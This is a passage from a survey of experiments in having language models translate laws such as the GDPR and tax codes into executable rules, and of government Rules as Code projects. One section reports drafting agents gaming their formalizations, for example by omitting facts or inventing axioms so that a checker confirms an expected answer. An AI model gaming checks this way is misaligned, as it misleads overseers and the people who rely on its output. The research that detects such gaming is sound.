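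A drafter can put the safeguard in a separate rule about what StrideSync must do now:

```
send_data_now
   ALL of:   portability_right
   UNLESS:   reasonable_doubt_about_identity
```

Doubt about the requester's identity is an exception because Article 12(6) doesn't require an identity check for every request. If the facts include no such doubt, StrideSync has to send the data.

Sometimes, however, whether a right applies depends on identification. Under Article 11(2), if a controller can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless she supplies information that identifies her. A shopping centre that counts visitors by random device codes might rely on this. A translator therefore has to check which provision an identity rule comes from before treating it as a safeguard.

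### The right rule with the wrong facts

In the story, BrightFit asks new users for consent to two optional uses of their data. Each use has its own switch, which is off by default, and users can continue without turning on either. BrightFit records which version of the text each user agreed to and makes consent easy to withdraw. A proposed redesign would turn the advertising switch on by default, make the withdrawal option harder to find, and record only a timestamp. The question is whether these changes comply with Article 7, which sets conditions for consent.

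Nguyen and colleagues found the rule tree adequate, but the drafting agent had taken the facts mainly from the old design. They included `not_default_opt_in` and `consent_record_kept`, but no atom for the pre-ticked switch or the hidden withdrawal setting. A small tree shows what can go wrong:

```
consent_design_complies
   ALL of:   opt_in_action_recorded
             consent_record_kept
   UNLESS:   pre_ticked_box
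             withdrawal_harder
```

With facts from the old design, the evaluator finds both conditions and neither exception, so it approves the redesign. Adding the two missing atoms corrects this answer, but the outdated atoms must also be removed. Otherwise the list would contain one atom for a switch that is off by default and another for a switch that is pre-ticked, and an evaluator that only matches labels would not detect the contradiction. It would still count `not_default_opt_in` as met in any rule that has it as a condition.

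The actual sample was labelled "false", which is correct for the redesign. Nguyen and colleagues don't print its rule tree, so the reason for the answer is unclear. The evaluator may have returned "false" only because the facts lacked an unrelated atom the tree required. A check of final answers would still count this sample as a success.

A related experiment suggests which facts models are likely to miss. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), studied factors, the yes-or-no features that CATO uses to compare cases. They took eight factors from trade-secret law and eight from credit card applications. In each domain, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote a case description for each of 254 combinations of factors, and the researchers then tested whether the models could identify the factors in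 the text. The models did best with concrete factors and worse with ones that depended on context, and they made more mistakes with short descriptions. Both models are now old, but whether withdrawing consent is "harder" than giving it also depends on context, because it requires comparing two procedures.

### Eight exceptions to rule out

The generated rule that required eight separate statements, one for each absent exception, concerned Article 9's ban on processing health data and other sensitive data. In shortened form:

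```
no_exception
   ALL of:   no_vital_interests_basis
             no_legal_claims_basis
             no_research_basis
             (five more)
```

The final answer was correct because the drafting agent listed all eight atoms as facts, but it could have been wrong with a less complete list. Suppose a higher rule prohibits processing when `no_exception` is true, and an insurer uses its customers' medical records to set prices. The file never mentions research, so nobody enters `no_research_basis`. `no_exception` is then false and the prohibition does not apply, so the insurer benefits from a research exception it never claimed. The prohibition applies in only one of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the eight atoms.

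The repair is to write the exceptions positively and list them under UNLESS:

```
processing_prohibited
   ALL of:   sensitive_data
   UNLESS:   vital_interests_basis
             legal_claims_basis
             research_basis
             (and the other exceptions)
```

The prohibition now applies unless someone establishes an exception. This also correctly puts the burden of proof on the controller, because Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their processing is lawful. The generated rule would have made the customer or the regulator disprove every possible exception.

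The reviewers also found redundant rules. One encoding used three rules in a row to conclude that no exception applied, each under a different name. Removing the middle rule would not change any answer. But a reviewer has to read all three, and each extra name is another chance for a mismatch like the one between `consent_withdrawn` and `consent_is_withdrawn`.

### Agents that worked backwards from the answer

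Nguyen and colleagues also report that agents sometimes "hack the formalization" to reach the expected answer. For example, when that answer was "false", an agent might extract no facts from the story. Under the closed-world assumption, every basic condition is then false, so an ordinary rule that depends on those conditions returns "false" whatever the story contains. The logical agent could correctly confirm that the answer followed from the rules and extracted facts, and only a comparison with the story would reveal the missing facts.

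They don't say how often this happened or where the expected answer came from. Their evaluator computes the answer after the agent has written the rules and facts, so the agent presumably worked out an answer from the story and then arranged the facts to match.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looks for this kind of behaviour in general logic problems. The models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from premises in English, contradicted them or remained uncertain. They translated the premises into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Gaming was rare when a model produced the translation and the proof together, even under conditions designed to provoke it. When the researchers separated the two stages, GPT-5 invented extra axioms while writing the proof, but comparing the two stages could expose this. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises, which a language model judge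 could not detect.

The DeepSeek-R1 result is the more worrying one for legal rules, because the four verifying agents were also language models acting as judges. An ordinary program could reject an empty list of facts, but a list that omitted one inconvenient fact would be much harder to detect, since it looks the same as an honest mistake.

### The review of Article 6

Before the GDPR experiment, the same researchers had reviewed an encoding of Article 6 in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* They ran their single ChatGPT-5 prompt once for each provision. The model wrote if-then rules and then a program in Prolog, which models handle better than PROLEG. Legal experts reviewed the rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

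The legal experts criticized where the model put some requirements. A person must be able to withdraw consent, and the controller must be able to prove that she gave it. The model made proof a condition of the main rule but put withdrawal in a sub-rule. It also omitted the requirement that a request for consent be in clear language, and it added compliance with the general principles of Article 5 to the rule for contracts. Those principles apply to all processing, so adding them to some rules and not others makes some legal grounds look stricter than they are.

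These criticisms partly reflect the experts' preference for having each main rule follow a single article, with related provisions in sub-rules. This arrangement makes an encoding easier to compare with the statute, but a different one could still give the same answers.

The model also changed the meaning of several provisions:

| What the GDPR provides, as the experts read it | What the model wrote | Effect |
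|---|---|---|
| Making a service conditional on unnecessary consent is one reason, among others, to doubt that the consent is free | Such consent is never free | Turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no test and ignores other kinds of pressure |
| Processing before a contract must be at the person's request | A sub-rule checks only whether the processing is necessary | Misses processing that the company started on its own initiative |
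| A legal obligation must come from EU or member-state law | Foreign law is excluded if it lacks "an EU legal mandate" | Suggests that some foreign law might qualify |
| Processing may protect a person's "vital interests" | The interests must be essential for life or physical integrity | Narrows the ground |

The omission about requests is easy to overlook because the model's statement is true, though incomplete. An insurer may process a driver's details to prepare a quote she asked for, but this ground does not apply if it compiles the same details about a driver who never contacted it. The sub-rule would not distinguish these cases because it covers only unnecessary processing.

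The experts' objection that private property can also be a vital interest is less convincing. Recital 46 of the GDPR describes the vital-interests ground as protecting an interest "essential for the life" of a person, and recital 112 mentions physical integrity or life. The prompt included an instruction to consult the recitals, and the encoding's wording is close to theirs. If the experts are right, the encoding is too restrictive, but it may simply reflect the narrower of two defensible readings.

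The researchers describe this study as a proof of concept. It covers one article and one model, and the articles and recitals that the model retrieved varied slightly when the researchers repeated the prompt. It lists kinds of error but not how often each occurred. It also doesn't independently support the later experiment, because all of that experiment's nine authors worked on this study too, and two of them designed Pythen.

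### How much the reviews can prove

The GDPR experiment is good evidence that language models can overlook serious errors when they check each other's legal rules. The annotators saw only samples that had passed with a score above 70, so every bad case they found had already passed the models' checks. The drafting agent had also revised its work using the verifying agents' feedback, which may have helped it pass their checks without making the rules more accurate.

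The experiment does not establish how common the errors are, because Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 samples were bad or how many errors involved each legal structure. They also selected samples with little ambiguity, so the results probably understate the difficulty of unclear cases. The drafting agent wrote its own stories and tailored each rule tree to one question. Its tree for Sofia has four conditions and one exception. The tree gave the right answer for her facts, but those facts are only one of 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

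Nguyen and colleagues had only one annotator judge each sample so that they could cover more samples, so they couldn't measure how often annotators would have agreed. The legal expert's review reduces the risk of careless mistakes but adds only one more opinion. Experienced coders differed widely when they encoded the Australian Copyright Act, and the dispute over vital interests shows that a reviewer's reading can be contestable too.

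There is even less evidence about particular legal structures. The paper's introduction, appendix and conclusion each list different problem areas, and only absolute rights and omissions appear in all three. None of the five printed failures involves an absolute right, a long disclosure list or a duty breached by omission, and the closest to a risk-calibrated duty is MediShip's balancing test. The paper also does not identify the provisions its authors regard as absolute rights, which matters because legislation can restrict even the right to object to marketing.

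The printed failures also only partly support the finding that the errors tend to be over-permissive. The SteelForm and MediShip encodings allowed too much, but the StrideSync encoding denied a right. The final answers were correct in the BrightFit case and for the negated conditions, though in both the encoding could have allowed too much if the rules or facts had been slightly different.

Nguyen and colleagues link to their curated dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Other researchers could use the samples to sort the errors by legal structure and have several lawyers review each one. But because the samples were selected for their clarity, they could not give a failure rate for the method as a whole. Estimating that rate would require a random selection from everything the drafting agent wrote, including the samples that never passed.

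## Experiments that test generated rules

The GDPR experiment gave no error rate for generated rules, but other researchers have tried to measure one. Some graded the rules with a checklist, some ran them and compared the results with an answer key, and some compared several encodings of the same provision. Their error rates vary widely, partly because the models, laws and answer keys differ. Some experiments also test whether a model can apply rules, which is a different skill from writing them. A model may write a correct rule for a tax and still miscalculate what someone owes when asked directly.

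### Grading rules with a checklist

Horner and colleagues took 22 extracts on complaint handling from Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies. They had language models translate each one into defeasible deontic logic, and then asked six questions:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the extract?
2. Is the rule valid in form?
3. Does it fit the meaning of the text?
4. Are obligations, permissions, prohibitions and negations in the right places?
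5. Does the rule have the right conditions?
6. Do the atoms have meaningful names, and does the model reuse them where it should?

Question 1 applies to the extract as a whole and the others to each rule. A rule that fails one question automatically fails all the later ones. The score for an extract is:

score = m × (average share of questions 2 to 6 that its rules pass)

Here m is 1 if the rules are complete and 0.5 if they are not. A stricter version of the score counts only perfect extracts.

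Question 1 is there because of cases like this one. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. A model wrote four rules (with shorter names here):

```
complaint, customer_consents   ⇒  [P] close_complaint
complaint, clause_c_complied   ⇒  [P] close_complaint
complaint, clause_d_complied   ⇒  [P] close_complaint
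complaint, clause_e_complied   ⇒  [P] close_complaint
```

Each rule is correct, but the ban is missing:

```
complaint   ⇒  [O] not close_complaint
```

The model translated the circumstances in which a company may close a complaint but omitted the word "only", so its rules don't ban closing complaints in other circumstances. Under those rules, a company could close every complaint on the day it arrives. If the four permissions pass all their questions, the extract scores 0.5, whereas a grader who checked only the rules the model produced would have given it full marks.

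In another attempt the model wrote the ban but gave it four conditions: the customer has not consented, and the company has not complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). Horner and colleagues consider these unnecessary, because the permissions already deal with those situations. The extra conditions can also do harm, because the ban does not apply when the file doesn't mention consent, as with the eight absent exceptions in the generated rule for Article 9 of the GDPR. But the flawed ban still passes questions 2 to 4, so if the other four rules were perfect, the extract would score (4 + 3/5) ÷ 5 = 0.92.

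Grading rules one by one can also miss how they work together. The atom `clause_c_complied` is a sensible name, but the models didn't use it when they translated clause (c) itself. As a result, no rule concludes that the company has complied with the clause, so the second permission never takes effect. The expert encoding also had one atom for whether a company could resolve a complaint within 15 days, while the models created several. Giving the models a list of their earlier atoms made them reuse more names, but often in the wrong places.

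The experiment also left out the ranking between rules, because the extracts seldom needed one. The rules on closing complaints do need one, because both the ban and the first permission apply when a customer consents. Without a ranking, five rules with a perfect score could still give the wrong answer.

For a second test, Horner and colleagues compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same extracts. A version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on 44 other extracts gave the best overall result. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 (80 per cent) matched an expert rule in both conditions and result. These matches covered 69 per cent of the expert rules. All the models in this comparison labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in the rules they wrote, but this measure does not count omissions, such as a missing prohibition.

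The expert rules had gaps too. If a customer is unhappy with the time limits or asks for urgent treatment, the code requires the company to explain how it prioritises complaints. The experts encoded only the first case. When a model encoded both, the comparison counted its extra rules as mistakes.

All eight models in the study, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and stronger ones would probably score higher. But a better model would not solve the problem of the reference. When the three coders of the Australian Copyright Act agreed on a vocabulary, the share of their terms that matched in meaning rose from about 50 to 85 per cent. Many of their rules still differed, but the comparison did not cover the results those rules produce. Two coders can divide a provision differently and still reach the same answer in every case.

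### Running encodings against deployed ones

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, compared generated decision models with expert-built ones on their results as well as their structure. A Dutch government website lets people check whether they need a permit for activities that affect their surroundings, such as putting up a wind turbine. It runs on decision models that experts built by hand, each a network of small tables that turn a user's answers into a result. Graus used 95 of these models as reference encodings and had GPT-5.1 write its own versions from the legal text.

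The model received the text alone, with a list of the actors, actions and objects in it, with a list of the inputs and possible results of the reference encoding, or with both lists. Five runs for each of these four set-ups produced 1,900 encodings. The list of inputs and results helped most, making the structure of the generated encodings 37 to 54 per cent more similar to the reference on a measure that compares the paths through the network.

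Graus then selected 58 reference encodings simple enough to test on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in total. On average, the generated encodings gave the same answer as the reference in 51 to 53 per cent of combinations.

This is a poor result, but the website would not necessarily misinform half its users, because the test gives every combination the same weight, including ones that hardly ever occur. Some of the references are also odd. Of the 24 that decide which obligations apply to an activity, 17 contain a placeholder input that is always false. Leaving those out raises agreement for this group from 43 to 57 per cent. The other 34 give a yes-or-no answer on whether a submission meets the requirements. Agreement there was about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

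The results also varied between runs. When Graus counted only the best of five runs for each reference, 19 of the 58 encodings matched completely and 29 matched in at least 90 per cent of combinations. But a drafter without a reference cannot tell which run is best. Models can probably do better now, because Graus ran GPT-5.1 with step-by-step reasoning switched off and newer models exist.

The most useful finding is that generated rules can closely match a reference in structure and still give different answers. One reference checks what a company has to submit about the noise from a wind turbine. The generated version scored 0.85 out of 1 for similarity but gave the same answer in only 30 per cent of combinations of inputs.

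A related model for wind turbines shows how this can happen. A company has a duty to notify the authorities if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea:

duty = electricity ∧ large rotor ∧ ¬wind farm ∧ ¬North Sea

If a model wrote ∨ in place of each ∧, a diagram of the encoding would look the same, with four inputs leading to one result. But the duty would exist in 15 of the 16 combinations of inputs instead of one, and the two versions would agree in only two combinations.

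The same formula shows that an encoding can score well and still be useless. An encoding that never imposes the duty agrees with the correct one in 15 of 16 combinations, or 94 per cent, but gets the only combination with a duty wrong. A tester therefore needs to know how often each answer occurs and to check the rare ones separately.

A generated encoding can give the right answers even when its structure differs from the reference. For a permit to install an alarm system, the generated encoding had two decision tables where the reference had nine, and it scored only 0.37 for similarity, yet it gave the right answer every time. The reference passed each input through several tables that didn't change it, and two of its four inputs could not affect the result. But across the whole test, 36 per cent of the structurally similar encodings agreed with the reference in fewer than half of the combinations.

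The design has a large gap because it doesn't test whether a model can decide which facts matter. Graus could compare an encoding with the reference only when the model had been given the reference's inputs and results, because otherwise the two would have had different inputs. Experts had therefore already made that decision. Nguyen and colleagues traced most of the errors in their GDPR rules to it. If the list of inputs for SteelForm's health checks had included "who wants to use the data", the model would have been much less likely to confuse the HR department with the medical provider.

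### Checking rules against what companies reported

A reference encoding is one reading of the law, and that reading can be wrong. If a generated encoding contains the same mistake, a test that compares the two will count it as correct. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reduced this risk by using records that other people had made for other purposes.

Korean law gives small and medium-sized companies tax and other benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies, for the financial years 2015 to 2023. Whether a company qualifies depends on the date, because new size limits took effect in 2015 but companies that had qualified under the old ones kept their status until 31 March 2018. This extension appears only in the transitional provisions of the amending decree,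 so a translator who reads just the main text will miss it.

Bae first wrote a rule by hand, which matched 89.1 per cent of the companies' statements. Four language models then wrote rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the right provisions, its rules agreed with Bae's in 98.9 per cent of cases but matched only 89.0 per cent of the statements. Grading the model only against the handwritten rule would have given an error rate of about 1 per cent instead of 11.

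The true rate is probably in between. Bae examined 60 of the cases where the handwritten rule and the statements disagreed. About a third seemed to involve a requirement, missing from the rule, that the company be independent of larger groups, and about a quarter involved events before the data began. Some companies may also have been wrong about their own status.

A baseline program that called every company small or medium-sized would have matched 66 per cent of the statements. Gemini's rules matched 86.6 per cent even when it received no legal text, so most of its success came from its training and from easy cases. Bae discarded the first round of runs because file names from the evaluation had appeared in 33 of 78 logs.

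The records also tested Bae's reading of an ambiguous sentence in the transitional provisions. It is unclear from that sentence whether companies that had outgrown the new limits were entitled to the ordinary three-year grace period after March 2018. The two readings give different answers for 189 statements, and 130 of these fit Bae's view that the companies got no grace period. That doesn't settle the law, since only a court could. The evidence is also sensitive to small labelling errors. A program had extracted the statements from the reports, and an audit found about 2 per cent of its labels wrong. Before Bae corrected them, the statements supported the two readings almost equally.

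A smaller comparison in the same study looked at a standard that calls for judgement. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to do a minimum number a year. A hospital's own forecast is enough unless the health insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae wrote a rule that compared past numbers with the minimum and tested it on 7,845 decisions. The rule agreed with at most 90 per cent of them. Always answering "allowed" would have matched 92 per cent but missed every refusal, while the rule identified most of them. The rule had most difficulty with hospitals below the minimum. Insurers accepted 34 per cent of these for 2021 and 64 per cent for 2022, when hospitals could cite the pandemic, and no threshold can reproduce such a change in judgement.

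### Writing tax rules and applying them

Tax law is convenient for testing because the answer is a number. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) used 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code. The answer key came from a Prolog version of those sections, which researchers had written by hand after editing the text to remove ambiguity. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes a real statute hard to encode.

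In one set-up, the model read the sections and worked out the tax itself. In another, it wrote a Prolog program with the rules and the facts, and a Prolog engine computed the tax. A program that failed to run or took more than ten seconds counted as no answer. In a third, the model wrote two programs separately, and the system gave an answer only if their results agreed.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
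|---|---|---|---|
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, writing a program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs that agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, writing a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two programs that agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |

o3 got more cases right by writing programs and GPT-5 by answering directly, so a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on the other. Programs did have an advantage for both models, because many of their failures were visible. A taxpayer who gets no answer can go to an accountant, but one who gets a wrong answer may simply file it.

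Newer models write much better programs, at least from clearer sources. *Law And Order* used American tax forms and their official instructions instead of statutes. GPT-6 wrote a program for the forms, and the answer key was a set of tax returns by accountants that the model had not seen. For the 2025 tax year, its first attempt got 95 per cent of the returns completely right. The researchers then compared each cell with sample returns from open-source tax software and had the model rewrite any cell that differed. After this repair, the program got every return right. When GPT-6 filled in returns directly, with access to web search, it got 66 per cent right. (The percentages suggest that this figure rests on about 50 returns and the others on about 40, so the comparison is approximate.)

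This is the best result for generated rules in any of these experiments, but the tax authority had already broken the law down into steps, named each input and fixed the order of calculation in its forms. Weaker models also did much worse with the same forms. Claude Fable 5.1 got 55 per cent of returns right at its first attempt and 72.5 per cent after the same kind of repair, though ordinary debugging raised this to 92.5 per cent.

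The researchers also took 50 cells from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and proved that 43 were equivalent to the reference version. Six of the other seven contained mistakes by the model. In the seventh, the reference was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) had models translate only the facts of each case into Prolog, and human-written rules computed the result. They found this more robust than having models answer directly when they changed the numbers in the cases or the rules. This supports using executable rules, but it doesn't show that a model can write them. They also found signs that models had seen the public tax cases during training. Jurayj and colleagues used cases from the same collection, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

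A model may also appear to reach its answers by running its rules when it does not. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and decide whether a given statement followed from them. A solver, an ordinary deterministic program, then answered the same question from the same formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 83 per cent of cases and the solver in 74.5 per cent.

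Models often filled in missing assumptions and reported conclusions that the formulas did not support, so the model's higher score did not come from better logic. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not strictly limit use to purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might accept the assumption that it does in many cases. But if a model makes that assumption silently, the formulas no longer explain the answer, and nobody can check it by reading them.

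### Finding the cases on which encodings disagree

All these tests need an answer key, which most provisions lack. Vernie and Grabmair instead compared encodings with each other. They had nine language models each write a rule tree for ten provisions of EU law, including Articles 6, 9, 17 and 22 of the GDPR, and then looked for cases in which two trees give different answers.

They illustrate the method with a fictional provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The provision then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, but doesn't say whether one is enough. Two translators could read it differently:

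```
may_keep_A
   ALL of:   legal_basis
   UNLESS:   period_expired
             erasure_requested

may_keep_B
   ALL of:   legal_basis
   UNLESS:   both_grounds

both_grounds
   ALL of:   period_expired
             erasure_requested
```

If there is no legal basis, both trees return "false". If there is one, they return the following:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
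| no | no | may keep | may keep |
| yes | no | may not keep | may keep |
| no | yes | may not keep | may keep |
| yes | yes | may not keep | may not keep |

The trees disagree in two of the eight possible combinations. With ⊕ for "exactly one of the two", these are the cases in which

A ⊕ B = legal basis ∧ (period expired ⊕ erasure requested)

Real trees have too many combinations of facts to list in a table, so a solver searches for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee different answers from two trees. A language model then turns such a set into a story that a lawyer can judge without reading either tree. For example, the lawyer might be asked whether a hospital may keep a patient's records if it holds them on a statutory basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure.

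Before comparing two trees, someone has to establish which of their atoms mean the same thing. The names match in this example, but each of the nine models generated its own names. Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 pair the atoms, and compared trees only down to the level of detail that both shared. If tree B also distinguished requests by post from requests online, the comparison would ignore that. Trees that share very little therefore look equivalent because there is hardly anything to compare, so they excluded such pairs.

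That left 304 of 360 pairs, and about half of these were not equivalent. As in the Dutch study, trees with similar structures did not always give similar answers. The share of two trees that Claude could match was almost unrelated to the number of ways they disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71 per cent of comparisons and Qwen 3.5's in 32 per cent, but these figures don't show which model is more accurate, because a model that disagrees with the rest may be right.

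The clearest disagreement concerned the EU's AI Act. Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, political opinions and certain other characteristics. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the generated case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 ban the system, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it.

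The four that allow it treat law enforcement as a separate exception, while the four that ban it also require lawfully acquired data. The text allows either reading, and Vernie and Grabmair found a similar division between the European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The disagreement here comes at least partly from the law itself. Any single encoding would have hidden that disagreement by giving a definite yes or no.

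Another disagreement was a plain mistake. The EU directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers from terms they did not individually negotiate. In the generated case, Maria joins a gym, and the manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She has no chance to change it, and the gym cannot prove she negotiated it.

Under the directive, a term always counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it. Kimi K2.5 combined these two provisions with ALL, so its tree protects Maria only if the gym drafted the clause in advance and fails to prove negotiation. Because the manager improvised the clause, the tree classifies it as fair. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 used ANY, and their trees classify it as unfair, which Vernie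 and Grabmair consider correct. Kimi turned the burden of proof, a procedural safeguard for consumers, into an extra condition for protecting them, the same kind of mistake as the identity check in the StrideSync encoding.

The method has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked that Claude Opus 4.6 paired atoms consistently, but not that it paired them correctly, and they noticed some pairs it had missed. Claude also wrote the stories, and a story that misstates the facts could lead a lawyer to attribute an error to the wrong tree. Several of the nine models now have newer versions, including the Claude Opus 5.5 that Bae tested, so the number of disagreements may be out of date.

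### Errors that every encoding shares

If two encodings contain the same mistake, A ⊕ B is false wherever that mistake decides the answer, so the solver finds no disagreement there. For example, if all nine models had translated the Australian rule on closing complaints and left out the ban, their encodings would all allow a company to close any complaint at any time, and the comparison would not detect the error.

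In the gym case, GLM-5.1 gave the right answer for Maria but shared another error with Kimi K2.5. Both trees treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", whereas the directive gives it only as one situation in which a term always counts as such. If the manager improvised the clause and refused to change a word, and the gym admitted this, there would be no dispute about proof, but both trees could treat the clause as negotiated because it was not drafted in advance. Vernie and Grabmair noticed the error by reading the trees, since comparing the two would not have revealed it.

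In the tax experiment, when two programs by o3 agreed on someone's tax, both were wrong in 9 of 74 cases, or about 12 per cent. When two programs by GPT-5 agreed, both were wrong in 5 of 36. Programs by different models would probably share fewer errors, but Jurayj and colleagues did not test this.

Models can also make the same error because they lack the same information. Each of the nine models received only the text of one article, without the definitions elsewhere in the same law, the recitals, official guidance or court decisions. For Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, all nine would lack the case law that rules out exceptions.

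Outside records can expose a shared error, but only if they include a case where the error changes the result. The accountants' tax returns in *Law And Order* covered about 73 per cent of the alternative paths through the program, so a mistake on one of the remaining paths would not have affected the perfect score. In the Korean study, one model received the current law without the transitional provision. Its rule applied the ordinary three-year grace period instead, which let companies that had outgrown the new limits keep their status. This rule gave the same answers as the correct one up to the reports for 2017, and different answers only from 2018.

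## Executable law in public services and as a check on AI systems

Governments have used handwritten encodings of laws for years, and people act on the answers they give. Many of these projects are called Rules as Code, which means publishing an executable version of a law alongside its text. The Dutch permit website that Graus tested models against is a similar service.

### New Zealand's Better Rules

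In early 2018, a team of New Zealand officials and one software developer spent three weeks testing whether a government could write legislation and code together. They chose two existing laws, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018). The first, the Rates Rebate Act, gives low-income homeowners up to $620 a year off their local property taxes, called rates. The second was the Holidays Act, from which the team took only the right to annual leave.

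For the rates rebate, the team wrote new legislative text, structured English and Python code side by side. The team included two legislative drafters and three business rules specialists from the tax department. It concluded that working this way had eliminated translation errors, but the report describes no outside review of the code.

The printed examples contradict that. One rule gives a subsidy to residents of retirement villages who have a unit there. Its code sets "has residential unit" to false and then requires it to be true, so no resident can qualify. In a simplified formula for the subsidy, the text multiplies by the rates bill and the code divides by it. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a bill of $2,000, the text (worked from left to right) gives $1 million and the code gives $25. Both versions also pay more to people with higher incomes, although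 the scheme is meant for people with low incomes. Drafters and programmers wrote these quick demonstrations together and nobody noticed the mistakes, though a single test case would have exposed each one.

The Holidays Act was harder because it promises four weeks of paid leave, and it is unclear what a "week" is for someone with irregular hours. The team began redesigning the entitlement, then withheld its draft and code because the redesign was speculative.

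A related tool went live in March 2018 on SmartStart, an existing government website for new parents, to help them find out which of about 18 benefits and tax credits they can get. The developers encoded "what was encodable" and used definitions and help text for rules that needed human interpretation. They checked their work with users, business analysts and the two agencies responsible for the payments. The tool sorts benefits into those a parent can definitely get, those they definitely cannot, and those that remain ambiguous. Even a basic term like "single" caused trouble, because one agency defined it by reference to financial, emotional and physical support, which left it unclear whether someone who was dating counted.

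### Community games in New South Wales

New South Wales began coding its rules with the Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which covers bingo, lotteries and trade promotions. Digital NSW's *An Australian first NSW translating rules as code to make compliance easy* describes an online questionnaire that organisers can use to check whether their game is permitted and whether they need an authority to run it. *NSW introduces digital rules engine* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reported at the launch that other organisations could also build the rules into their own software and adopt later changes automatically. These automatic updates can quickly spread mistakes as well as corrections to everyone who uses them.

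Falamaki and Kazi, two members of the team, explain in *Rules as Code* that they translated the rules by hand and tested their interpretation with reproducible test data. Such tests can show that the program matches the team's reading of the regulation, but not that the reading is right. Neither account mentions an independent legal review. In *Community Gaming Regulation 2020 (NSW)*, Mowbray (2020) wrote a second encoding for a legal information institute. Comparing the two encodings could have revealed differences like those Vernie and Grabmair found between language models.

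Mowbray's version has separate entries for the person conducting the game, the organisation that benefits and the registered club. Encodings of ordinary regulations can therefore handle roles, at least where the regulation names the kinds of organisation in advance. SteelForm's case was harder because two organisations wanted the same data for different purposes.

### French benefits and taxes

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) used their language, Catala, to encode the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law, which appears next to the code so that a lawyer can compare them.

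They compared its results with the government's official benefits simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so they read its source code, which belongs to a project called OpenFisca. There they found an error in a different rule. High earners get reduced family benefits, but Article L755-12 exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories:

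```
reduce_for_high_income
   ALL of:   income_above_cap
   UNLESS:   one_child_overseas
```

OpenFisca had left out the exception, so it underestimated what these families could receive. In the terms used for the GDPR encodings, the simulator was over-restrictive. Comparing results had not revealed the error, and Merigoux and colleagues found it only while looking for something else. They reported it, and OpenFisca's developers corrected it.

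This bug is known to have affected the simulator's estimates, but not necessarily anyone's payments. The benefit agency's production software is a separate system, which Merigoux's *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (2022) describes as 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Heydari and Leowald's *Closing the Loop* instead places the bug in the agency's software, which would mean that families had lost money.

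Lawyers helped design Catala and are supposed to review each program as a programmer writes it. To test whether lawyers could read the code, Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a short program for an American tax provision and secretly reversed one comparison, replacing "at most" with "at least". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging because the students had never programmed and had received about two hours of instruction, but the result is also a reason not to treat a lawyer's approval as proof that the code matches the law.

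The French tax authority computes income tax with an older language that it developed itself. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, a tool researchers built by reverse-engineering the authority's system, and reports that the authority was moving its production system to Mlang. According to Bae, Mlang passed all 476 usable tests for 2018, which the authority's lawyers had written. This is the best-documented check in any of these programmes, though it covers only the situations the lawyers thought to include.

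### Which laws agencies choose

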